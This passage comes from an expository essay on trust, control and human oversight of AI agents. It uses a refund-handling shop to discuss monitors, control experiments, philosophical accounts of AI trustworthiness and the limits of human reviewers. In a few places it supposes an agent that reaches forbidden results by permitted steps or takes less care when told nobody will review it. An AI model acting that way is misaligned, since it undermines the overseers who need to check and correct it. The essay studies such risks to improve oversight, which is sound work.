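According to *Trust and control*, a control also creates a need for new trust: in the control or whoever operates it, in the agent as something people can monitor, and possibly in an authority that stands behind it. The choice of who does the checking determines where much of this trust goes. Falcone and Castelfranchi list four possibilities, and the shop could adopt any of them:

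- If the agent checks its own work, the shop has to trust the agent's reports as well as its decisions.
- If a second program does the checking, the shop has to trust that program, and also trust that it won't make the same mistakes as the agent.
- If the employee does it, the shop has to trust her attention and the accuracy of what she sees on her screen.
- If nobody does it, the shop has to trust the agent's decisions or accept the losses.

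Too much trust in the monitor can undo its benefit. At 95% accuracy, the agent makes 50 wrong decisions a day. If the monitor catches 80% of them, 10 get through. If the managers believe that it catches 98%, they expect only one to get through, and they may decide that the employee no longer needs to read a sample. They would then have nine more errors a day than they expect, without their best means of finding them.

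Trusting that people can monitor an agent is different from trusting its judgement. An agent might decide claims very well and still keep poor records, or reach forbidden results by permitted steps. An agent with mediocre judgement that records every step accurately is less of a problem, because the employee has a fair chance to correct it.

The authority to intervene matters because a monitor usually can't fix problems alone. Suppose a shop employee finds that an AI agent keeps refusing claims for damaged goods, and she asks her manager to suspend it. If the manager does nothing because he or she is worried about the backlog, the shop has a working monitor but no effective control. The employee may also check less carefully once she learns that her reports change nothing.

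In practice, the shop can avoid an endless series of controls, each needed to justify trust in the last, by choosing controls that are easier to judge than the agent. Anyone can test the ceiling in the payment software by trying to send $201. There is no such test for the agent's reading of a rambling email, and a second AI model is nearly as hard to judge as the agent. Control can therefore replace trust in something the shop understands poorly with trust in something it understands better. If the control is as obscure as the thing it controls, the shop gains much less than it may appear to.

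### An experiment on restricting people

So far, the controls have either helped or had no effect. *Trust and control* also claims that control can make the controlled party less reliable. The best-known evidence for this comes from economics. In *The Hidden Costs of Control*, Kosfeld and Falk (2006) had people play a game in pairs. Economists call the players the principal and the agent, but "worker" is a clearer name for the agent here, because the shop's agent is software.

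The worker begins with 120 points and the principal with none. The worker decides how many to give up, and the principal receives two points for each one. If the worker gives up 40, they both end up with 80. A worker who cares only about his own earnings gives up as little as he can.

Before the worker chooses how much to give, the principal decides whether to impose a minimum or leave him free to give nothing. Kosfeld and Falk ran three treatments, with a minimum of 5, 10 or 20 points. If all workers were selfish, the principal would always earn more by imposing the minimum, because each worker would give exactly that amount instead of nothing.

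Most workers gave less when the principal imposed a minimum than when the principal left them free. When the minimum was 5 or 10, principals who chose not to impose it earned significantly more than those who did. When it was 20, the difference was not statistically significant. Most of the workers who reacted badly to the restriction told Kosfeld and Falk that they took it as a sign of distrust.

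An invented group of ten workers shows why requiring a small minimum contribution can be worse than requiring none or a large one. Four are selfish and give only what they must. The other six give 30 points if the principal sets no minimum and 20 if the principal sets one.

| Minimum | Each selfish worker gives | Each generous worker gives | Average given | Principal's average earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
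| None | 0 | 30 | 18 | 36 |
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 14 | 28 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 | 16 | 32 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 40 |

If the principal sets any minimum, they lose 10 points from each generous worker. A higher minimum recovers more of that loss from the selfish workers, and in this group the principal breaks even at a minimum of 15. With fewer selfish workers, the break-even point would be higher.

Leaving the workers free also seems to encourage them to cooperate. Castelfranchi and Falcone had criticised theories in which trusting someone always gives that person a selfish reason to disappoint the truster, pointing out that trust may also give the person a reason not to. A worker who gives 30 points to a principal who chose not to restrict him is responding to trust in this way.

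### Where the effect weakens

Other researchers have found the same reaction, but often not the same loss for the principal. FORRT's *The Hidden Costs of Control*, a page in an atlas of replications, lists one replication of the study, by Ziegelmeyer and colleagues in 2012, and records its outcome as mixed. The team ran the experiment four more times and largely confirmed that the hidden costs exist, but in most of these repetitions the costs were too small to make control a failure. A manager can therefore still come out ahead by imposing restrictions that annoy some people.

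Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2020), in *Reactions to (the absence of) control and workplace arrangements*, found an even better result for control. Principals could set no minimum effort, a low minimum or a medium one, and workers then chose an effort level up to 10. Some pairs played in a laboratory and others over the internet, to roughly represent office work and working from home. Effort rose with the level of control in both settings, and principals earned most by choosing the highest level available.

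The older effect persisted, though. Some workers rewarded principals who left them free, and they did so more in the laboratory than online. The players repeated the game with new partners, and Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer arranged the pairs so that nothing a worker did could affect how a later partner treated him. The workers therefore had no strategic reason to be generous, which makes it more likely that they were responding to how the principal had treated them.

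It isn't clear why control benefited principals here when it had failed in 2006. This time, players could learn from experience, principals could choose among restrictions, and extra effort cost workers little but was worth a great deal to principals. Any of these changes might have mattered, and comparing the two experiments can't separate their effects.

The weaker reaction online fits a hypothesis of the economist Bruno Frey, who argued that control does more damage in close relationships than in distant ones. Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer review three earlier experiments on closeness, which give Frey partial support:

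- Dickinson and Villeval (2008) let principals choose how likely they were to audit a worker's output. Monitoring generally made workers try harder. Tighter monitoring reduced effort only among pairs who had met and talked face to face.
- Masella and colleagues (2014) put players into artificial groups, partly by their taste in paintings. Control worked about equally well within groups and between them.
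- Riener and Wiederhold (2016) gave some pairs a shared experience by having them play a cooperative game first. Control reduced effort more among these pairs than among people who had worked alone.

A preference for the same painter may be too weak a bond to make distrust hurt. Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer explain this similarly, noting that the shared game gave players good experiences of each other to look back on.

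Kessler and Leider (2016) found that workers held back effort only when one side alone imposed the control and it fell more heavily on the worker. Together, the experiments suggest that people react less to having fewer options than to what the person restricting them seems to think of them.

None of the players had a job to lose, and most of these experiments used points instead of real work. Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer also note that the principal in their game could observe effort perfectly. A manager at the shop can't, because counting the cases an employee opens won't reveal whether she has reacted to a rule by reading them less carefully.

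### Would a software agent react in the same way?

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to settle whether language models give less when someone monitors or restricts them in a game like this. The explanation for why people do doesn't transfer easily to the refund agent, because it has no points of its own to keep and nobody has shown that it can resent being distrusted. If resentment is the only reason people give less under control, the shop can restrict its agent to any degree and lose only what the restriction itself prevents.

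But a minimum can lower performance without causing resentment, because it carries information. Suppose the agent has been offering customers about $15 when a parcel is late, and the shop adds the instruction "offer at least $10" to stop a few stingy offers. The agent may treat $10 as the normal amount and start offering it to everyone. Some of Kosfeld and Falk's workers may have reasoned this way, although most of those who reacted badly mentioned distrust.

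Language models also learn from human writing, including stories and complaints about distrustful bosses. A model could therefore reproduce the human reaction to a distrustful instruction without the feeling behind it. The result would be the same for the shop, but less predictable, because another model, or the same model after an update, might not have learned the reaction.

An experiment could separate these explanations fairly cheaply. Researchers could give a model a real task, such as drafting replies to complaints, and vary what it learns about the minimum:

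| What the model learns | Less effort here would suggest |
|---|---|
| The manager set a minimum because she doubts the model's work | A reaction to distrust, if the other two conditions show no drop |
| A random draw set the same minimum | A response to the restriction itself |
| Most replies reach a certain length, and no minimum applies | The model treats the figure as a target |

The task would have to look quite different from the original game. Kosfeld and Falk's results were published 20 years ago, so a model that recognises the game might just reproduce them.

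Until somebody runs such a test, the shop can learn more about its employee than about its agent from the experiments on people. She is also controlled, and she can certainly notice when her employer doubts her. Suppose she opens 80 cases a day because she cares about the customers, while a colleague on another shift opens 10. If the shop requires each of them to open at least 50, the colleague will probably check more, but the first employee may take the rule as an insult and drop to 50. The rule would look like a success because the total would rise from 90 to 100, but the shop might have lost 30 careful checks and gained 40 grudging ones. Kessler and Leider's result suggests that the shop could reduce this risk by agreeing on the number with both employees and accepting an obligation in return, such as having a manager answer every fault report within a day.

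## When people trust an automated system, whom do they trust?

The shop's employee may work differently if her employer trusts her, but nobody has shown that the same is true of the refund agent. Because of this difference, some philosophers think people can trust the employee, the shop and the supplier, but can only rely on the agent. Others think a machine deserves trust if it does its job dependably. Which view is right affects whom a customer should blame for a wrongly refused refund, and what a company has to do before it can fairly ask for the customer's trust.

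### Trust as a reason to act

Al (2023), in *(E)-Trust and Its Function*, argues that we shouldn't apply the word "trust" to AI systems. He draws on the philosophers Karen Jones and Thomas Simpson, who explain trust by how it helps people who depend on one another. His summary for general readers, *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, gives the argument roughly as follows:

1. People need help from others to reach many of their goals, so they are vulnerable if the others let them down.
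2. Unlike the weather or a car, other people can respond to what someone expects of them.
3. Trust makes use of this. When someone tells a friend a secret, a trustworthy friend treats that trust as an extra reason to keep quiet, though not always a decisive one.
4. A party that can't respond to trust therefore can't be trustworthy, however dependable it is.
5. Current AI systems can't respond to trust. YouTube doesn't recommend better videos to people who trust it.
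6. People should therefore rely on AI systems and direct their trust to the developers and organisations behind them.

One objection is that people already trust many things that aren't human, such as dogs and courts. Al replies that a dog can respond to its owner's trust, and an institution can respond through the people who work in it. He adds that a hospital whose staff were indifferent to their patients' trust wouldn't be trustworthy even if it delivered perfect care. But many patients would gladly accept perfect care from such a hospital. Al could answer that they would be relying on the hospital rather than trusting it, but then it is less clear what they lose by not being able to trust it.

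Two other objections are that some people do feel trust towards machines, and that relations with machines may need their own standard. He replies to both that the function of trust gives us a reason to judge every case by the standard for trust between people.

The fifth step is the hardest to defend for newer systems. Al limits his claim to "narrow AI", and his examples are recommendation and navigation software, which don't take pleas as input. The refund agent does read sentences, so if the employee writes "I'm counting on you to look at the photographs", it may look at more of them. But "look at the photographs" might work just as well, in which case the agent is following an instruction and the employee's trust has no effect.

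The shop could test this by giving the agent the same instructions twice, adding the second time that nobody will review its decisions. If the agent then took more care, it would be responding to trust somewhat as the friend does. Taking less care would also be a response, but one that gives the shop a good reason to keep checking.

The sixth step also concerns blame. Blaming a company can change what it does, whereas blaming Google Maps for a wrong turn doesn't change the next route it suggests. This fits DeBardeleben's point that the consequences of an agent's mistakes fall on people and institutions. The advice is sound for the customer with the broken blender even if the fifth step is wrong, because the shop can pay her and change its rules.

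### Trust as dependable function

*Trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Simion and Kelp, 2023) bases trustworthiness on obligations instead of responsiveness. On this account, being trustworthy means being disposed to meet one's obligations, and an artefact's obligations come from its function. A later reply to critics, *Trustworthy AI* (Kelp and Simion, 2024), uses the human heart as an example. A heart's function is to pump blood, so there are facts about what it should do when properly connected, even though it has no will. Similarly, an AI agent whose function is to settle refunds should settle them correctly, and the more strongly it is disposed to do so, the more trustworthy it is. It doesn't need to know that anyone trusts it.

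Critics object that if we can trust a refund agent, and not just rely on it, it must be able to betray us, which sounds odd. Kelp and Simion answer with an example from the philosopher Katherine Hawley. A man brings extra sandwiches to work every day. His colleagues may predict that he will bring them tomorrow, but he doesn't owe them any, so they have no right to feel betrayed if he comes without them. Trust therefore differs from reliance in that we expect something because it is due, rather than because it usually happens. An AI system has a function, so we can expect things of it because they are due.

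This reply works only if it uses "betrayal" in a very weak sense. A car is supposed to start, but most drivers with a flat battery would say that it had broken down, not that it had betrayed them. Kelp and Simion also reply that ordinary speakers talk about trusting cars all the time, so anyone who says people can't trust cars has to explain why so many speakers are mistaken.

They also make the practical argument that AI systems now diagnose some cancers much better than doctors do, and that patients who don't trust these systems may refuse to use them. That gives hospitals a reason to show patients how well the systems work, but it doesn't establish whether the patients' resulting attitude is trust or reliance.

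A more damaging problem is that a system's function may not serve the person who is supposed to trust it. The philosopher J. Adam Carter gives the example of YouTube's recommender, whose function is to keep people watching. It could fulfil this function perfectly while spreading conspiracy theories. Kelp and Simion reply that the recommender would then be trustworthy at keeping people watching, and that their account implies no more than this. Their reply is consistent, but it makes the word "trustworthy" much less useful to a viewer. If a shop set up its agent to pay out as little as possible, the agent could be trustworthy in this sense to the shop's accountant, while the shop's customers would still have good reason to avoid it.

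Average accuracy can hide a milder form of the same problem. Suppose 950 of the day's 1,000 customers write in English, and the agent decides 98% of their claims correctly. The other 50 write in other languages, and the agent decides only half of their claims correctly. Overall, it gets 931 + 25 = 956 claims right, or 95.6%. An agent whose function is to be right 95% of the time is doing its job, even though it gets half of the smaller group's claims wrong.

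One way to repair the account is to derive a system's obligations from its role instead of its function. People expect a claims clerk to explain a refusal. An agent that does the clerk's work would have the same duty, unless the employee knows the case well enough to explain it herself. *Keep Trusting*, a paper defending the notion of trustworthy AI, similarly proposes applying that notion to the ethically relevant aspects of how people design and use these systems. Both proposals would let a customer call the stingy agent untrustworthy. They also require somebody to decide what a good clerk owes a customer, which can't be worked out from the agent's function alone.

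### What each side has to concede

Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, treats the dispute as partly a choice about which concept of trust would serve people best. He compares accounts that require the trusted party to have advanced capacities, such as goodwill, with accounts that don't. In one account of the second kind, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen defines trust as relying on something without questioning its reliability, which means a climber can trust a rope.

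These accounts also disagree about trust in people. According to a well-known story, the people of Königsberg relied on the philosopher Immanuel Kant to take his walk at the same time each day. He had made them no promise and may not have known that they relied on him, so on the more demanding accounts they merely relied on him. On Nguyen's account, they trusted him once they stopped wondering whether he would appear.

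The view that only people can properly be trusted makes it harder to express distrust of a system, a problem Viehoff thinks the debate has overlooked. If it is a mistake to trust a refund agent, it seems to be a mistake to distrust it too. On this view, a customer who says "I don't trust that program" has misspoken, even though she may have noticed a real fault. Those who hold the view must also accept that trustworthy people can build a bad system, so trusting the supplier doesn't remove the need to examine the agent.

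People who think machines can be trustworthy have to concede that a machine can deserve trust for a task without giving everyone it affects a reason to trust it. They also have to find someone other than the machine to hold responsible. The philosopher Philip Nickel, whose account Viehoff also discusses, accepts that trust and responsibility can fall on different parties. On his account, people who give a medical AI system discretion over something they value can expect it to serve its purpose, but they blame its designer if it fails.

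*Network of AI and trustworthy* (2023), by the philosopher Fei Song, starts from the opposite position and reaches a similar compromise, requiring the technology to be reliable and the people involved to be trustworthy. Kelp and Simion object that a network can treat some groups unjustly even if every part of it meets its standard. Suppose the shop's staff mean well and the agent judges photographs accurately, but the shop accepts claims only with a photograph. Customers without a camera would have their claims rejected. Song's two conditions therefore seem necessary but not sufficient.

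According to Viehoff, it wouldn't matter which concept of trust people used if they all shared it and knew what they meant. When they don't, a shop that advertises "an AI you can trust" may mean that the agent is accurate, while a customer may think the shop has promised to look after her. The dispute matters less for designers than it first appears to. An employee can be more or less willing to depend on the agent whether or not we call that trust, and her beliefs about the agent's competence and willingness, which Castelfranchi and Falcone describe, still help to explain why.

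### Trust in relationships that AI mediates

In *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026) treat trust as a relationship that both parties have to maintain, whereas the arguments so far treat it as something one party places in another. They draw on relational ethics and especially on Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which people become persons through their relationships with others. They criticise regulators and companies for treating trust as a property that engineers can build into a system and auditors can certify. In their view, trust in AI is trust in relationships that AI mediates. A customer who deals with the refund agent is also dealing indirectly with the shop, the supplier and the lawmakers who set the rules for both.

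This agrees with Al that trust belongs among people, but it requires more of them. Each side accepts some vulnerability and some responsibility, and when one side fails the other, it has to acknowledge the failure and repair the relationship. Amugongo and colleagues propose four principles:

- Communitarianism means designing for the good of the community, with its members taking part in the important decisions.
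- Respect for others protects each person's dignity, and also the relationships they live in.
- Integrity means acting honestly and consistently, even where no law requires it.
- Design publicity means explaining from the start what a system is for, how it works and why its designers made it that way.

They then attach steps to each phase of ordinary software development, illustrated with a system that advises doctors on antibiotics.

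| Phase | Proposed step | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | The people affected help to set the system's goal | Patients, doctors and pharmacists agree to aim for fewer inappropriate prescriptions without worse outcomes |
| Data collection | Communities help to decide which data to use | Patients can limit the reuse of their records without penalty |
| Design and development | Users help to design the system and its explanations | Doctors say whether an explanation fits the patient in front of them |
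| Evaluation | Users help to define success and look for failures | They check whether the system serves some groups of patients worse |
| Deployment | Developers audit the system, report failures and can restore an earlier version, with a mixed committee overseeing them | A dashboard shows doctors how often the system fails |

Nobody has tested this set of steps as a whole. The antibiotics adviser and a second case, an AI tutor for schools, are illustrations, and Amugongo and colleagues describe their work as a theoretical model without measures for evaluating trust. They cite earlier studies in which designing AI systems together with clinicians and other users improved trust. Those studies support the design step but provide little evidence for the other steps.

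The proposal also suits some settings better than others. A clinic may see the same patients for decades, so the patients have time to build a relationship with it and a reason to attend workshops. An online shop's customers may buy once and never return, and they don't form much of a community. The shop could still take the more modest steps, such as asking a few customers whose claims were refused what they would have considered a fair explanation, or restoring an earlier version of the agent if an update makes it worse.

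### When distrust is the right response

Both the relational view and the talk of trustworthy AI tend to treat more trust as the goal. In *Healthy distrust in AI systems*, Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues (2025) argue that distrust is sometimes justified and worth encouraging. In their example, a health insurer uses a system to estimate a customer's risk of future illness, then raises her premium or refuses her cover based on the estimate. Even if independent agencies have certified the system as accurate, secure and fair, she has good reasons to distrust it. The insurer would make money if the system overestimated her risk, whether or not it does. She can't see how the system works, and she may think that a machine shouldn't make such a decision at all. A better score on a technical checklist might help with her inability to see how the system works, but it wouldn't address her other reasons.

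Trust is specific to a task, so a person can trust a system for one task and distrust it for another. Paaßen and colleagues think this combination may be typical of healthy distrust, since it reflects an accurate understanding of what the system can and can't do.

They use Luhmann's distinction between risk and danger to explain why people in different positions need different attitudes. A risk is harm that may result from one's own decision, while a danger is possible harm that comes from outside. Pirates were a risk for a sixteenth-century sailor who chose to cross the Atlantic, but a danger for a slave forced onto the same ship. New technology can turn a danger into a risk. Before there were umbrellas, rain was a danger, but where umbrellas are easy to get, someone who leaves home without one risks getting wet.

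Luhmann connected trust only with risk, which people take through their own decisions. People facing a danger have nothing to decide, so they can at most be confident that things will turn out well. An insurer takes a risk when it installs a scoring system, but the person it scores faces a danger, so on this view it makes no sense to ask her to trust the system. She can still criticise the insurer and the rules it operates under, as a citizen might criticise a government's decision to build a nuclear power station nearby.

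Most of the shop's customers are in her position, since they chose a blender and not a refund agent. The shop could turn part of the danger into a risk by telling customers about the agent before they buy and letting them choose a person instead. But, as the umbrella example suggests, the shop could then tell a customer who didn't choose a person that she accepted the risk. The offer is fair only if choosing a person is easy and the shop still corrects the agent's mistakes for customers who use it.

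Paaßen and colleagues review experiments in which a distrustful state of mind helped people in unusual situations, where their routines were less useful, and made them more creative. However, distrust can lead people to reject correct information. The psychologist Ruth Mayo recommends pausing to consider whether a claim is accurate before accepting or rejecting it, but this helps only people who already know something about the subject. The insurer's customer probably can't judge a medical risk score however long she pauses, so distrust can protect her only if somebody with more knowledge and access acts on it.

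### The reassurance of a human reviewer

Organisations often respond by adding a person to oversee the system. The EU's AI Act will require effective human oversight of high-risk systems, to reduce harm and help build trust in AI. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an article on the psychology of this requirement, describes two imaginary hospitals that use an AI tool called DocBot to plan treatments. One follows DocBot's plans automatically, and the other has doctors review them. Most people would probably prefer the second hospital.

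Patients may trust an automated system more when a doctor is involved because they assume that the doctor catches mistakes, considers their individual circumstances, can explain the plan, might change it if they object, and will answer for it if it goes wrong. In-Mind adds that even a person whose role is purely symbolic can make a system feel more familiar, much as a picture of a credit card makes paying by phone feel more familiar.

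The assumption about mistakes is the easiest to check. In the example, DocBot is right in 90% of cases and doctors working alone are right in 80%, so a doctor who always insisted on her own judgement would lower the hospital's accuracy to 80%. Suppose instead that she reviews 1,000 of DocBot's plans, 100 of which are wrong, and corrects half of the wrong ones. If she also spoils 50 of the 900 correct plans, or about 5.6%, the hospital gains nothing. If she spoils 10% of them, it ends up with 900 + 50 − 90 = 860 correct plans, 40 fewer than with DocBot alone.

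Research suggests that such losses are common. In-Mind reports that people struggle to tell accurate outputs from inaccurate ones, and that when AI outperforms people, the two together rarely do better than the AI alone. It also reports a growing number of studies in which the public and the people affected by decisions feel more comfortable with AI when a person is involved. It concludes from these findings that the mere presence of a reviewer can create unwarranted trust.

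The conclusion is plausible, but it combines two separate bodies of research. In-Mind gives no figure for how much trust a reviewer adds, or for how much of that trust the reviewer's work fails to justify. A direct test would describe the same system to three groups, telling one that it has no reviewer, one that a reviewer catches 5% of its errors, and one that a reviewer catches 80%. If the second and third groups trusted the system equally, the second group's extra trust over the first would come mostly from the reviewer's presence. Participants should also be asked why they want a reviewer. Someone who mainly wants a person to complain to might reasonably value a reviewer who catches few errors, if that reviewer can change the decision.

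Companies have an obvious temptation to reassure customers by saying that a person approved a command. This would be true even of the clearly dangerous command that most of Anthropic's testers approved.

### Building distrust of overseers into institutions

Democracies have long faced a similar problem, because voters can't watch every official. They therefore design elections, courts and the separation of powers on the assumption that officials may be incompetent or corrupt. The sociologist Piotr Sztompka called it a paradox of democracy that people can trust their institutions partly because those institutions are built on distrust. The same approach can apply to the people who oversee AI, who may lack the skill to find errors or have reasons to ignore them. This includes both overseers who can influence a decision before it takes effect and those who review it afterwards. Six principles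 follow from this approach.

| Principle | What it asks for | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Justification | Reasons for using the system, and evidence that its oversight works | The shop mixes known errors into the employee's cases and records how many she finds |
| Periodical mandates | Fixed terms for outside auditors, so that they don't depend on pleasing a client | The shop changes its auditor every three years |
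| Collective decisions | Several people deciding together | Three people decide whether to accuse a customer of fraud |
| Limited competence of institutions | Limits on the powers of any one overseer | The employee doesn't audit her own reviews, and no auditor has the last word on its own work |
| Justiciability and accountability | Ways to appeal, complain or go to court | A customer can take a refusal to someone who had no part in it, and then outside the shop |
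| Transparency | Openness about what the overseers do and how well they do it | The shop says whether a person read the claim, and publishes how often reviewers change the agent's decisions |

The first and last principles would do most to keep customers from being falsely reassured by a reviewer who adds nothing. The shop would have to measure how many errors the employee catches, and customers could see the result. Transparency also requires the shop to disclose any help she gets from software. If a second AI model picks out the suspicious cases for her, it is incomplete to tell customers only that a person reviewed the work.

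The principles can conflict. A new auditor is less likely to have grown close to the shop's managers, but also knows less about the agent than the old one. Collective decisions protect against one dishonest reviewer, but they don't reliably make up for a lack of skill. Suppose three reviewers decide by majority, and each independently recognises a wrong accusation with a probability of 0.6. The group's probability of recognising it is 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648, only slightly better than a single reviewer's. If each reviewer's probability is only 0.4, the group's is 0.4³ + 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 = 0.352, which is worse than a single reviewer's. Adding reviewers also helps very little if they all read the same misleading summary, because their judgments are then not independent.

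These principles are meant mainly for public bodies, which owe citizens reasons and whose citizens can't switch to a competitor. A private shop may find some of the principles too expensive to apply to a $15 refund. It could apply justification and transparency to the system as a whole, since that cost doesn't rise with each claim, and use group decisions only for accusations of fraud.

The employee may also take the planted errors as an insult, as some workers did in the experiments on control. The shop can make that less likely by telling her in advance that it plants errors and by testing every reviewer the same way. Managers could also help by accepting the principles that constrain them, which would mean publishing their reasons for using the agent and letting someone else hear appeals against their decisions.

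## What are the objections to designing oversight around control?

So far the shop has dealt with most of its problems by adding a control, such as a payment ceiling, a morning review or planted errors that test the employee. Control-centred design means continuing to add controls, with little attention to the relationship between the overseer and the system. Some critics object that an overseer can have every formal power and still be unable to use those powers. Others think that complete control over a humanlike machine is ethically suspect, or that restrictions crowd out cooperation and ignore the people the system affects.

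### When the power to intervene isn't enough

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examines what automation leaves for people to do in industrial plants. Errors by designers who want to remove the human operator can be a major source of trouble once the plant is running. These designers also leave the operator whatever they can't work out how to automate. The job becomes an arbitrary collection of tasks, and the designers may have given little thought to supporting the person who does them.

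The operator has to monitor the automatic system and, when it fails, either take over or call someone more experienced. Taking over requires manual skill to steady the process and cognitive skill to diagnose the fault. Inner Airmanship's blog post *Isn't it ironic, don't you think* (2018) quotes Bainbridge's warning that physical skills deteriorate without use. An experienced operator who has only been monitoring may therefore have become an inexperienced one. Operators also take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual.

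The shop's employee is in a similar position. Suppose she used to settle 60 requests a day, and the agent now passes her only the ten it can't classify. She no longer handles the ordinary requests that she learned to compare odd ones against. If the agent breaks down in the week after Christmas, she has to deal with 1,000 requests a day while out of practice and without the colleagues the shop let go when it bought the agent.

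There is recent evidence of such a loss of skill among doctors. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. In examinations carried out without the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, 28.4% of the time before the clinics introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in workload or in the mix of patients may explain part of the fall.

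Attention can fade as well as skill. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) explain in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that automation bias is especially likely when a system works well, because it is then rational for people to turn their attention to other tasks. If the employee opens 50 cases a day and the agent is right 95% of the time, she comes across two or three errors a day. If it is right 99.9% of the time, she comes across one about every 20 working days, so she has less reason to expect an error and less practice at recognising one.

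In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) used concerns like these to argue against a popular kind of law, which requires people to oversee algorithms used by governments. He surveyed 41 such policies. Some limit decisions that a machine makes alone, as the EU's data protection law does, while others stress human discretion, as Canada's directive on automated decisions does.

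Green argues that policies requiring people to oversee algorithms have two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people can't do what the policies expect of them. Second, the policies therefore lend legitimacy to faulty or controversial algorithms without fixing what is wrong with them. For example, a welfare office could buy a dubious program for predicting fraud, require a caseworker to confirm each result, and tell the public that a person makes the final decision. If the program flagged innocent people, the office and the supplier could both blame the caseworker.

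Green proposes that institutions take on more of the oversight. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm for the decision and produce evidence that its plan for human oversight works. The public would have to review and approve this justification through a democratic process before the agency could adopt the algorithm. The welfare office might have to test whether caseworkers notice the program's errors. If they noticed only one in ten, the office would have to improve its plan or give up the program. This proposal resembles the principle of justification for overseers, but adds the public's approval. That approval can't guarantee good evidence, since voters and their representatives may like a program for other reasons.

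This research does not establish that people are unable to oversee machines. Sterz and colleagues describe the results as mixed and cite cases in which operators did identify a system's errors. In one promising method, the machine offers a short list of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the list has one entry, the machine decides alone. Otherwise, a person picks from the list. For certain tasks, people and machine together were more accurate when the person had to choose from the list. Because the method works by restricting the person, it gives some support to those who defend control.

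### Equipping the overseer

Sterz and colleagues take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. A person can reliably reduce a risk if some available action would avert it, she knows that the action is needed, she is able to carry it out, and she wants to. They derive four conditions for effective oversight from this.

| Condition | What it requires | How an overseer can lack it | What would help at the shop |
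|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She can make a real difference to the system or its effects | The stop button doesn't work | A short delay in which she can block a payment |
| Epistemic access | She knows enough about the risk and how to avert it | She has only seconds to understand a warning | The customer's original email next to the agent's summary |
| Self-control | She can choose an action and follow it through | The work is so dull that her mind wanders | Breaks and more varied work |
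| Fitting intentions | She means to reduce risks, while giving other interests their due | She uses her position to discriminate against applicants | Pay that doesn't depend on how many cases she closes |

An invented calculation shows why it matters which condition is missing. Suppose the agent makes 50 wrong decisions a day. The employee has a working way to stop 90% of them. Of those, she has enough information to recognise 40%. She is attentive for 80% of the ones she could recognise, and willing to act on 95% of the ones she notices. The share of wrong decisions she prevents is

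0.9 × 0.4 × 0.8 × 0.95 ≈ 0.27

or about 14 of the 50. If the shop gives her the means to stop every wrong decision, the first figure rises to 1 and she prevents about 15. If it leaves her powers alone but doubles the share of errors she can recognise to 80%, she prevents about 27. Another approval button would hardly help her, but better information would. The same calculation counts against removing controls. If the shop halved her means of stopping errors, from 90% to 45%, she would prevent only seven.

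Sterz and colleagues don't offer a formula like this, and they leave open how much effectiveness is enough in a given setting. They do identify measures that can help in one way and harm in another. An overseer who must account for her decisions may pay closer attention, but if she has to file a report each time she overrides the system, she may stop overriding it when she can't explain her doubts well. An overseer's roles can also conflict. In their example, a personnel manager has to prevent unfair hiring and also invite only the best candidates. When the system ranks people unfairly, correcting it means inviting candidates who look weaker on paper, which her second role discourages.

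The account also affects who is to blame. Sterz and colleagues argue that a person with causal power, epistemic access and self-control over a risk is morally responsible for dealing with it, so effective oversight amounts to moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. An employee with 29 seconds per case and a misleading summary is therefore not responsible for the errors she had no way to see. The shop could be, since it chose the staffing and the screen. If courts and managers accept this reasoning, it directly answers Green's worry that organisations will use the overseer to shield themselves from blame.

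These findings support equipping overseers better, not weakening their controls. Bainbridge's operator needs practice and support, and taking away his controls would leave him worse off. Green's proposal would let the public stop an agency from using an algorithm at all, which is stricter than any approval step. The practical objection does show that control takes more than adding a button. To keep her skill, the shop's employee might spend two hours of an eight-hour day settling 20 claims by hand, at six minutes each. Some systems may act too fast, or in ways too hard to understand, for any realistic amount of training to help. The shop would then have to rely on limits in the software or keep the system out of that work.

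### Control over machines that resemble people

Most discussions of AI treat control as a means to safety, so more control seems better. Nyholm (2022), in *A new control problem?*, asks when complete control over a robot or AI system is unambiguously good. He describes several aspects of control, including whether the system follows a person's values or instructions, how well the person understands it, and whether they can monitor it, intervene in what it does, and change or stop it. A person has the most control when they have all of these in full and keep them across a wide range of circumstances.

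Direct control can be bad even for safety. Nyholm takes an example from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in which a self-driving car obeys every spoken order. If a passenger on a motorway tells it to stop, it stops where it is and may cause a crash.

Nyholm argues that the value of control depends on who controls whom. People admire self-control, and many philosophers consider it good in itself. Kant, for instance, counted it as part of a person's inner worth. But controlling another adult is usually wrong in itself, with slavery as the extreme case. If control over an AI system can count as self-control, it may be good in itself as well as for its results. If the system is a person, or represents one, complete control over it may be bad even when it prevents accidents.

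Nyholm describes a control dilemma about humanlike robots. Losing control of one might be unsafe, but controlling it completely would be, or would represent, controlling a person. He doubts that robots will ever have humanlike minds, so his objection rests mostly on what such control would represent. Beating a robot that looks and acts like a human being may glamorise violence against people, even though the robot feels nothing. He thinks wanting to dominate such a robot could express something similar.

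Nyholm's examples differ in how much they resemble people. Erica, a robot by the Japanese researcher Hiroshi Ishiguro, looks like a real woman, so he finds it troubling to want complete control over it. The Tesla Bot that Elon Musk presented in 2021 had a human shape but no face, and Musk promised that people could overpower it or run away from it. Nyholm sees no need for its human shape, whereas a therapy robot for children with autism may need one. He advises developers not to make humanlike robots without a strong reason, and to control any they do make in a way that acknowledges that controlling real people is wrong.

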